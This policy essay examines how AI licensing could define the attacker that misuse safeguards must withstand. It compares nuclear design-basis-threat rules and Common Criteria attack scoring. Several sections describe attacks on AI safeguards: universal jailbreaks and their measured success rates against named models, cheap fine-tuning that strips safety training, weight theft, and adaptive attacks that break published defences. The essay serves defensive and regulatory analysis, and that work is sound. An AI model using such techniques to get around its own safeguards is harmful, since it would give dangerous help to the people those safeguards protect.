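# Defining the attacker that AI misuse safeguards must withstand in licensing proposals

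## What is a reference adversary, and why would an AI licence need one?

A reference adversary is a written description of the attacker whom a system's safeguards must withstand. Nuclear regulators, certifiers of secure products and cryptographers each have their own version. Some proposals for artificial intelligence would require a developer to hold a licence before releasing a powerful model, and the regulator would have to conclude, among other things, that the model is safe against misuse. The regulator can't test this until someone specifies the attacker, because a filter that stops an amateur for a month may delay an intelligence service by less than a day.

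Computer security researchers faced this problem earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about image classifiers and the small, deliberate changes to a picture that make a classifier misread it. Researchers kept proposing defences that others soon broke. Carlini and colleagues asked anyone proposing a new defence to supply a threat model, meaning a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. If the defender can dismiss every successful attack as one the claim was never meant to cover, no experiment can count against it. If the claim covers every conceivable attacker, it is false, because somebody who can tamper with the model's internals will always succeed.

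### What the attacker is up against

Many of the most capable models are hosted, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's servers. The developer protects such a model with misuse safeguards, which are measures to stop people from getting seriously harmful help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical company. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. One classifier screens each request before the model receives it, and another screens each answer before the user sees it. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to open new accounts, and the company reports the worst offenders to the police. It also pays people to report vulnerabilities and retrains its defences every 24 hours.

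A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works for nearly any request, so someone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Somebody attempting a long and difficult project needs many answers, so a jailbreak that yields only one is much less useful to them.

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's servers. The model consists of weights, which Lawfare describes as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Whoever has the weights can easily switch off the request and answer filters, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, and no ban or patch will reach that copy. The training to refuse is stored in the weights, but fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, can remove it. The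 developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can get them. An attacker would have to steal the weights of a hosted model, although customers can also remove its refusal training if the developer sells fine-tuning access. In an experiment that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of an older hosted OpenAI model through the company's own paid interface for less than $0.20.

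An attacker can steal the model's weights or misuse the model through normal access, and a description of the attacker has to make clear which it covers. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes security for the weights as well as measures in and around the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves out theft of the model.

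### What a regulator would have to find

A licensing finding is the regulator's formal conclusion, on stated evidence, that an applicant has met the conditions for a licence. The applicant might argue for it with a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They say that safety cases can inform licensing decisions, among others. They include who can reach the model, and how, as part of the setting, and require the developer to state the conditions under which the argument holds.

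The AI Security Institute gives an example of turning a policy into a testable requirement. A company's rules may forbid users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with its model. The institute would have the company require its safeguards to prevent such attacks, and considers it valuable to specify which threat actors the company has in mind. Specifying them is good practice for a company assessing itself, but seems closer to indispensable for a regulator, since two applicants could otherwise meet the same condition by defending against very different attackers.

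AI licensing is mostly still at the proposal stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law. In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme in June 2026 and disclaimed any mandatory licence (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary in name only, because the government used export controls that same month to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not released the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it specified an attacker.

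### Why an attacker is different from a failing valve

Engineers can often estimate how safe a machine is from its record. If three valves in a thousand failed last year, and neither the valves nor their use has changed, about three in a thousand will fail next year. Probabilistic risk assessment combines estimates like this for many separate failures to calculate the chance of an accident. A regulator can't estimate the risk of jailbreaks in the same way.

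Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* why estimating the likelihood of each hazard does not work when the hazard is a person who thinks. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. He skips the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they look hopeless, and picks the middle one. The experts' ranking has therefore ensured that the attacks they thought most likely will not happen.

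The attacker does not even need to see the defender's analysis. In another of their examples, he can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, and success with either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or the deaths from either plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender protects only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance he learns that it would not and switches to A. Protecting only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives in expectation, while splitting the protection saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The attacker's research has changed the best defence without making either plan easier. Someone probing a chatbot can do similar research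 with little effort, since they learn something from every refusal.

Tests on real models show that jailbreaks can succeed far more often when experts choose the techniques than when they are combined at random. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from a fixed pool of known techniques, first at random and then with experts choosing the combinations. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one field of harm, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 expert ones. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. Random testing exposed the same weak spots that the experts then exploited (the rank correlation was 0.93), but it badly underestimated how often a competent person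 would get through (about 6% against 77% for Grok).

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yielded no universal jailbreak under either procedure. That is a real difference in strength, but a limited number of trials can miss rare failures. In an extreme case described by Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, and a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker would search for that failure deliberately rather than try inputs at random.

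Attackers also share what works. Timm and colleagues drew many of their techniques from forums, chat servers and social media, where people share and improve jailbreaks. By contrast, a valve cracking in one plant does not cause valves elsewhere to crack. An attacker who cannot get past one model's safeguards can also look for another model whose safeguards fail.

A safeguard's past failure rate does not give the chance of a breach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally shown near-zero rates of successful attack. Attacks fitted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Both sets of figures can be accurate because a breach rate depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard, so it means little unless both are known.

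### What goes into the description

Describing an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities is enough for a research paper, but a licence would need finer divisions. Nine seem useful: the attacker's goal, skill, money, time, knowledge of the system, access, number of attempts, accomplices and tools. Here they are for two invented attackers.

| Component | Lone user with a laptop | State team seeking the weights |
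|---|---|---|
| Goal | Working help towards a weapon that could kill many people | A complete copy of the model weights |
| Skill | Comfortable with computers, no scientific training | Professional intruders and machine learning engineers |
| Money | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Time | Evenings for three months | Two years, full time |
| Knowledge of the system | Public documents and forum gossip | Internal designs from an earlier break-in |
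| Access | Two paid accounts, no fine-tuning access | None at first, later whatever one employee can reach |
| Number of attempts | 5,000 requests before bans end the effort | Constant probing from outside, very few tries inside |
| Accomplices | None, apart from strangers' advice online | Forty colleagues and a bribed employee |
| Tools | Public jailbreaks and a rival company's chatbot | Unpublished software flaws and a private data centre |

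A regulator would need almost entirely different evidence for these two attackers. A red team (people or programs permitted to attack a system to find its weaknesses) can imitate the lone user with ordinary accounts and some patience. The chat service's filters hardly matter against the state team, so the regulator would want to know about networks, buildings and staff vetting. A developer could do well against one attacker and fail completely against the other.

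Skill, one of the nine, covers two separate things, since a person can be very good at getting round filters and know no biology. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone who lacks experience in the dangerous field, then ask for a red team whose members are on average more competent than such a novice.

The number of attempts an attacker gets, or query budget, can by itself change whether a safeguard passes. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten attempts and 63% for a thousand. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than this, so a failure rate per request gives a regulator rather little information.

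Security researchers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and to rely only on small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning as well. A regulator could assume a less informed attacker, but the finding would then depend on the developer's ability to keep its filter design secret.

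The components can also substitute for one another. A novice who can buy a universal jailbreak needs no skill at evasion, so the hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever their price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. An adversary defined as "unskilled, with $30,000" may therefore be fairly dangerous, depending on which jailbreaks are for sale at the time.

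### Resources or methods

One of two ways to define a reference adversary is to state what resources the attacker has. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This definition covers any attack that such a person could mount, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

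A definition by methods states which attacks the safeguards must stop. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, wrote one in their Minimal Standard. It covers 67 known techniques and rules for combining them, which together give more than 100 million possible attacks. They deferred attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses to later versions. They acknowledge that a model that passes may therefore still be insecure, although one that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection.

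A list lets different testers run the same techniques and compare results. Nobody can run "everything that $30,000 and a few weeks will buy", so a regulator who defines the attacker by resources has to use a red team as a stand-in and argue about whether it was good enough. But a list goes out of date as attackers invent new techniques. A novice with $30,000 becomes more dangerous whenever a new technique gets cheap, so a definition based on resources keeps up without being rewritten, which matters a good deal for a licence meant to last for years.

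### What the description leaves out

A reference adversary is a requirement set by a regulator, whereas a threat forecast is an estimate of who will attack, how often and by what means, and can turn out to be wrong. The reference adversary may be more capable than any attacker seen so far, if the harm would be grave enough. It may also be less capable than attackers who plainly exist, if the regulator thinks that a private company cannot reasonably be expected to stop them. Forecasts should still inform the choice, as they do for the design basis threat, the nuclear regulators' version of a reference adversary.

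A licence holder does not have to withstand attackers more capable than the reference adversary, who make up the residual threat. Carlini and colleagues apply a similar rule in research. If a defender claims to resist changes to an image up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may be informative, but it does not break the defence, because the defender never claimed to resist it. Applying this rule to licences has an uncomfortable consequence. If a regulator licenses a model because its safeguards withstand lone users, and a foreign intelligence service then steals the weights, the regulator's finding remains correct despite the theft.

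## How does nuclear regulation define the attacker a plant must withstand?

American nuclear regulations have included a reference adversary, called the design basis threat, since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The commission licenses the country's civilian reactors, and licence holders must be able to defend against this adversary "with high assurance", a standard that does not specify a probability.

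Section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1) describes two attackers. Power reactors and certain fuel plants must withstand an attacker who wants to sabotage the plant and release radiation. The fuel plants hold material that could go into a bomb, so they must also withstand a thief. The public requirements are the same for both attackers, but the secret details differ.

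### The public description

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote the rule in March 2007. Its notice announcing the change, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), compares the old and new wording clause by clause. The main differences for sabotage were as follows.

| Feature of the attacker | Before 2007 | 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | "Several persons" | One group, several groups, lone individuals or a mixture, through one or more entry points |
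| Skill and commitment | Military training, dedication | The same, plus willingness to kill or die |
| Knowledge | Not mentioned for outsiders | Enough to pick out the equipment that matters |
| Inside help | May include one knowledgeable person | Knowledgeable help, with no limit to one person |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
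| Transport | A four-wheel-drive vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | In a four-wheel-drive vehicle | In any land vehicle or a boat, possibly timed with an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not mentioned | Included |

The attackers also carry explosives and incapacitating agents, as they did under the old rule. An insider may help passively, by passing on information, or actively, by disabling alarms, letting the attackers in or joining the attack.

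Small changes in wording altered what a plant had to withstand. Under the old text, automatic weapons were the most powerful weapons a plant had to face. When the commission deleted "up to and", they became an example, and it could add heavier weapons later. Commenters also argued that an owner might read the "or" in a draft's phrase "one or more teams" as a choice, and prepare for one team while ignoring the possibility of three. The commission did not concede that the phrase was ambiguous, but it rewrote the clause so that a plan able to handle only one formation would fail.

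The public rule covers six of the nine components of a reference adversary listed earlier: goal, skill, knowledge, access, accomplices and tools. It does not cover money, preparation time or the number of attempts. Omitting the number of attempts probably matters little for an armed raid, because the attackers are unlikely to get a second chance.

Every comparable plant must withstand the same attacker. One commenter thought that each plant should have its own design basis threat, because locations and surrounding populations differ. The commission answered that those differences belong in the plant's security plan, which it reviews and approves, and not in the description of the attacker. The commission does exempt research reactors from the rule, because most hold little nuclear material, in forms that are hard to disperse.

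### Secret details

The commission gives the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons in restricted "adversary characteristics documents", not in the public rule. It shows these documents only to people with clearance and a need to know. It bases them largely on intelligence, and they would help anyone planning an attack.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 2007 that the public rule contains every binding requirement and that the restricted documents are guidance on how to comply. American law lets an agency issue guidance without the public notice and comment required for a new regulation. The commission can therefore change the details after any of its periodic threat reviews, provided they still fit the wording of the rule. For example, it could make the truck bomb heavier because the rule gives no weight, but it would have had to amend the old rule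 to replace a bomb carried by a four-wheel-drive vehicle with one carried by a boat.

Both critics and supporters of the industry disliked this arrangement. Some commenters called it secret rulemaking. Industry commenters wanted the commission to make the documents part of the rule, so that owners would have a say whenever the details changed. The commission refused, partly because that might have forced it to publish the documents, but it agreed that future changes would need a documented evaluation.

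The commission had shown drafts to the industry's trade association and to two states, New Jersey and Illinois, but not to other interested parties. It replied that people without clearance could still comment on how many attackers, how much explosive and which weapons a plant should face, and that many had done so. Those people did comment, but had no way to find out whether the commission took their advice.

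### How the definition changed after September 11

The commission has reviewed the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it decided that parts of the design basis threat were too weak. It strengthened them on April 29, 2003, by sending orders directly to licence holders. Plants had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen employees more thoroughly.

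Because these were orders, the public had no chance to comment on them. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued. They argued that the commission had unlawfully changed the rule without following the required procedure. The suit became moot when the commission agreed to write a new rule.

In August 2005 Congress also told the commission to revise the design basis threat and listed twelve factors for it to consider. Seven were kinds of attack: by several large teams, with help from several employees, by suicide attackers, by water or air, with large explosives and modern weapons, with sophisticated knowledge of the plant, and on shipments of spent fuel. The other five were the events of September 11, an assessment of physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats, long-lasting fires, emergency planning, and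 theft of nuclear material.

Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider these factors, but the commission insisted that it did not have to adopt them. It included multiple groups, suicide attacks, wider insider help and boats in the rule, and explicitly added cyber attacks after a commenter asked for this. It left out fires because it considered a fire a result of an attack, not a characteristic of the attacker. It covered shipments of spent fuel in a separate order.

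The commission received 919 comments on its proposal and published the final rule on March 19, 2007. It expected existing plants to need no further changes to their security plans, because the plants had already made the necessary changes under the orders. For about four years before the final rule, plants had been preparing for a stronger attacker than the one in the published regulation.

### The dispute over nineteen attackers

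Nineteen hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks, and several commenters wanted plants to be able to withstand at least a comparable number of attackers. Others asked for protection against several large groups of up to two dozen skilled attackers. The commission disagreed that the attacks set a minimum of nineteen. It noted that the government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated them as one act by four teams.

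September 11 involved nineteen attackers if it is counted as one attack, but an average of slightly under five per attack if it is counted as four. The commission considered both counts in a larger statistical analysis but did not reveal which it preferred. Its staff looked at group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared them with earlier analyses to find long-term trends. They separately studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on protected sites, which are rare.

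The resulting number of attackers is secret, so outsiders can judge only the method. Past group sizes seem a rather weak guide to how many people would attack a nuclear plant, for the reason Brown and Cox give about attackers who think. Most of the groups in such a sample chose easier targets, and a group that had studied a plant could recruit as many people as it thought it needed. The separate study of protected sites partly addresses this problem, but it had few cases.

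To define the attacker, the commission considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. It did not aim for the worst case because, as it pointed out, there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. Other federal agencies review the result.

### What a private guard force can reasonably face

Under the commission's governing standard, the design basis threat is the largest adversary that it believes a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Guards at nuclear plants generally have only the weapons that civilians can buy, and the commission thought it unreasonable to require a defence that would need anything more. It excluded attacks by aircraft, for example, because stopping one would take military weapons.

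Some commenters suspected that the word "reasonably" was a way to consider cost without saying so. The commission denied having done this and agreed that it may not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, as a federal appeals court had held in 1987. But it said cost could be considered when choosing among ways to meet the requirements, which it describes in the restricted documents and other guidance.

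Other commenters complained that the phrase was too vague to show where an owner's duty ended. The commission argued that detailed criteria would needlessly limit its judgement, which rested on 30 years of experience. Without such criteria, the public has no independent test of what is reasonable. The attacker a plant must withstand also depends partly on which weapons guards may legally carry, which has no direct connection with how dangerous terrorists are. Congress had recently let the commission authorise more powerful weapons for guards, and the commission accepted that better defences could justify a stronger design basis threat in future.

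### Who deals with anything worse

The government is mainly responsible for the residual threat. The commission described defending important infrastructure as a responsibility it shares with the military, the Department of Homeland Security, the police and other agencies. It declined to define where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins, because it wanted the two to plan a combined response. If attackers were stronger than the design basis threat, it expected the guards to keep fighting, though less effectively.

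Some commenters thought federal forces should take over if private guards could not handle the full threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that it had no power to deploy troops or nationalise the guards, and did not want to. A federal guard force would need more than 7,000 people and might well cost over $1 billion a year. Each plant would also have separate employees for running the reactor and defending it, and the two groups might get in each other's way during an emergency.

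A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, frees owners from defending against enemies of the state. The commission adopted it in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, and meant it mainly for attacks that only a foreign military could carry out. That rule excludes attackers based on who they are, while the design basis threat sets a limit based on what attackers can do, whatever their nationality or sponsor. A terrorist group stronger than the design basis threat is part of the residual threat even if nobody would call the group an enemy of the state.

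Owners must still be ready to limit the damage from such an attack, even though they do not have to stop it. Since 2002 the commission has required them to plan how they would keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosions.

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court over the 2007 rule, joined by the State of New York, mainly because it excluded air attacks. They claimed that the commission had acted arbitrarily and contrary to law, according to Senior Circuit Judge Hall's summary in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the challenge on July 24, 2009, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), although Judge Thomas dissented in part. Congress had told the commission to consider air attacks. The commission did so and decided to exclude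 them, and the court let that decision stand. The judges were reviewing whether the commission had acted lawfully, so their ruling is poor evidence of how large the excluded danger is.

### Testing the defence with mock attacks

The commission tests whether guards can carry out a plant's security plan by staging a mock attack, called a force-on-force exercise, at each power reactor site at least once every three years. It plans each exercise using the plant's target sets, each a minimal combination of equipment and operator actions whose joint loss would probably cause the harm that security is supposed to prevent. The mock attackers try to reach and disable everything in a set before the guards stop them.

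The rule allows the attackers to split into several groups but does not require it. They study the plant's defences and may decide that a single group has the best chance. Letting them choose gives the exercise some of the adaptability of a real enemy, which a fixed checklist would lack.

A team trained for the role has played the attackers since October 2004. At the time of the 2007 rule, the security company Wackenhut managed this team and also guarded many of the plants, so commenters saw a conflict of interest. The commission acknowledged the appearance of a conflict but replied that some members worked for other companies, that nobody could attack the plant where they worked, and that the commission designed, ran and judged every exercise. These precautions address the most obvious ways of cheating, but it is harder to tell whether a team drawn from plant guards attacks with as much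 imagination as outsiders would.

Little of the evidence from the exercises is public. Congress requires a classified and an unclassified report on them each year, and the commission publishes the unclassified one. Under its 2007 policy, the commission would disclose in its public letter about an inspection whether an exercise at a named plant had produced findings, but it would keep the details secret because they could help someone plan an attack. One commenter asked for an annual report card on every plant, but the commission instead offered the unclassified report, which gives overall performance.

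The exercises are also few. The commission tests each plant once every three years, or about ten times in thirty years, and the guards, equipment and plans change between tests. A run of successes would show that the plant can defeat a competent team of the assumed strength, but it would be too short to reveal a defence that fails, say, one time in fifty.

### The 2026 proposal

On June 23, 2026, the commission proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules. President Trump had ordered the commission in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called the 253-page document an "omnibus" overhaul because it covers subjects ranging from employee drug tests to spent fuel storage.

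The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would amend dozens of sections but leave the definition of the attacker in 10 CFR 73.1 unchanged. It would change how certain a plant must be that it can withstand that attacker, what the plant must prevent, and how often its guards must practise.

"High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean practically the same thing, and that security rules should not demand zero risk. If the commissioners are right, the new wording would have little effect.

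The proposed change to the security goal could matter more. At present, security must protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent any radioactive release large enough to cause doses above set limits. The commission says this would suit new reactors without a conventional core, and that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

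Owners who adopt the new goal would also look for "achievable" target sets. A set would count as achievable if the design basis threat adversary could disable it, the operators could not fix the situation in time, and its loss would irreversibly push the release over the dose limits. If the owner of a small reactor showed that no such set exists, even without guards, alarms or operators, the plant would be exempt from the rest of the main security section for power reactors, including the requirement for armed responders.

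An attacker somewhat stronger than the commission assumed would still meet armed resistance at a plant with guards, but this change would make the assumption about the attacker's explosives part of the reason an exempt plant has no armed guards. An error in the restricted documents could therefore do more harm than it does now.

Plants that still need armed responders would no longer have to keep at least ten. Owners could rely partly on police or other offsite forces, or entirely on them with the commission's prior approval. Owners would have to show that barriers could delay the attackers until help arrived.

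The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed cutting the required number of tactical drills for guards from four a year to two, and requiring each guard to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. Each site would still hold at least one mock attack a year, and the commission's own exercise, held every three years, could count as that year's. The mock attackers would have to match the design basis threat as closely as possible. The commission argues that existing plants have mature training programmes and that mock attacks are only one part of them. It asked for comments on whether the same reductions should apply to owners of new reactors, who may have no such record.

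In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. The proposal would replace detailed instructions with goals that owners could meet in different ways. For instance, they could use sensors that detect intruders in the dark instead of lighting the grounds to a prescribed brightness. The commission estimates that the changes together would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry.

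Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the only purpose of the proposed changes is to save money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objected that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He also argued that local police have other priorities, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

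Lyman's first objection is valid because the change would loosen the standard. A goal of preventing serious core damage requires a plant to stop an accident sequence before any release, while a dose limit allows damage as long as the release stays below the limit. His second objection is strongest for plants that would rely on the police alone. Those plants would need prior approval and barriers that delay attackers, which partly answers the objection. But neither requirement would improve police training, and the proposal would exempt the police from the training standards that apply to the plant's own armed guards. The comment period closed on July 27, 2026.

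## How do product certification and cryptography limit the attacker they consider?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes one attacker for all comparable plants. Product certifiers instead define a series of increasingly capable attackers, and a manufacturer usually chooses the most capable one its product should withstand. Cryptographers assume limits on how much an attacker can compute and how many requests it can make, then calculate its chance of success.

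The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as passport chips and payment terminals. A laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Attack potential is the scheme's score for the effort an attack takes.

### Scoring an attack

The current scoring table is in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), whose copyright holders include security agencies from twelve countries. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

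| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4, up to two months 7, up to three 10, up to four 13, up to five 15, up to six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack cannot work) |
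| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The window of opportunity measures the attacker's access to the product. It is "easy" if an attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, and "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies. Evaluators give no points for motivation because they can rarely turn it into a probability of attack, but motivation helps the manufacturer decide which level to aim for.

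A product at level 1 or 2 of the five levels must resist a Basic attacker, and one at level 3, 4 or 5 must resist an Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attacker, respectively. The total for a successful attack determines which levels the product can still reach.

| Total | Attacker needed | Levels the product can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
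| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

A product fails if even one successful attack has too low a score. If an attack needs a stronger attacker than the chosen level covers, evaluators call the weakness a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

Suppose a canteen's customers pay for coffee with a chip card that stores their credit, and an engineer finds a way to stop the card from deducting the price.

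| Factor | What the engineer needed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | An expert, because the attack was new | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | A manual that the manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 40 cards, most of which she ruined | 4 |
| Equipment | A laptop and an ordinary card reader | 0 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

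The attack requires a Moderate attacker, so the card can reach level 3 but not level 4. If the manual leaked and another expert needed only two weeks, the total would fall to 12 and the card would also fail level 3.

The example shows how much the score can depend on secrecy. An attack that is trivial for anyone who has critical information gets 11 points for that information alone, enough for the product to pass level 2. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the manufacturer would get no credit for keeping its design secret.

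The table also gives a lot of points for time. An attack that takes a layman five months scores 15, while one that needs several experts, one day and specialised equipment scores 12. That may be reasonable if the layman has to work throughout, but not if a program can run unattended. Common Criteria acknowledges that the points are not mathematically proven, and evaluators may have to adjust them for a particular technology. Weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may also be easier to exploit together.

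A limit on attempts affects the score only by making the attack take longer. In the methodology's example, users choose a PIN of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit PINs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but its counter resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 minutes, or about 42 hours. This attack gets 1 point in the example, although the methodology's table seems to require at least 2 (one for the time and one for the access). Either total is far too low for the product to pass.

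### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives a single score that covers both finding an attack and carrying it out. The Common Criteria scored the two separately before version 3.1, according to JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, European guidance for products such as payment terminals.

Smartcard evaluators still make the distinction, following *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They first score the work of finding the attack and writing step-by-step instructions, then score the work of a different attacker who follows those instructions on another card, and add the two scores. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body, notes in a comparison that the point values and thresholds also differ from the general method's.

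Because the coffee card is a smartcard, a European laboratory would give 13 points for finding the attack: 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for the manual, 2 for the cards and 1 for equipment. If the engineer then posts a program that does the difficult part, a colleague with no special skill needs an evening and a card reader to repeat the attack. That adds 5 points: 3 for time and 2 for equipment. The total of 18 means that the card resists only a Basic attacker, one step lower than under the general method.

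After publication, the attack is worth 5 points for everyone except the engineer. The total of 18 doesn't show this, because an attack that scores 5 to find and 13 to repeat would get the same total but spread much less easily. The smartcard table partly corrects for this by giving more points for slow repetition. An attack gets 5 points for time if finding it takes over a month, but 8 if every repetition takes that long.

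ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, but acknowledges that this is a worst case, since rival criminal gangs may keep their methods to themselves. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack scores no points. A universal jailbreak posted on a forum is similar, because an expert may need weeks to find it but a reader only has to copy it, until the developer blocks it.

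An attack's score can also fall while the product stays the same. The time and expertise that went into inventing a new kind of attack count only until a date the certification body sets. Evaluators classify equipment mainly by price, counting anything up to €10,000 as standard and anything over €200,000 as bespoke, so an attack can lose points when its tools get cheaper.

Evaluators may spend less time on an attack than the attacker would. ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. Evaluators may estimate how long the full attack would take, provided they can justify the extrapolation. They may also practise on special samples with some defences switched off. They then score the attack both with and without those samples, and normally use the lower total.

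### What happens after certification

The European Union's version of the scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if a national authority agrees.

During that time the manufacturer must watch for new vulnerabilities. When it learns of a possible one, it must analyse the impact and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. If only an attacker stronger than the certified level could exploit the weakness, the certificate remains valid, but the manufacturer must keep checking whether changes in how people use the product make the attack easier. If a weaker attacker could exploit it, the manufacturer must propose a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

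The certification body can suspend a certificate while it waits for a fix. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, but the national authority can extend it to a total of one year. The manufacturer must tell customers about the suspension and stop advertising the product as certified, although the certificate formally remains valid. A manufacturer that neglects its duties, including those on vulnerabilities, has at most 30 days to correct the failure. If it proposes no adequate remedy, it faces suspension or withdrawal of its certificate.

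Every product sold under the certificate must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory tested, which makes repairs awkward. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) treats a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires re-evaluation. But a manufacturer whose patching process was certified in advance may release a patch for a critical vulnerability before the laboratory has finished evaluating it, provided the manufacturer submits the patch within five working days. The hypothetical AI company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its defences every 24 hours, so it would need an arrangement like this for almost every update.

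Attackers may also improve without anyone reporting a flaw in a particular product. The laboratory can then repeat the parts of its evaluation that the new threats affect. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one that lasts longer. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

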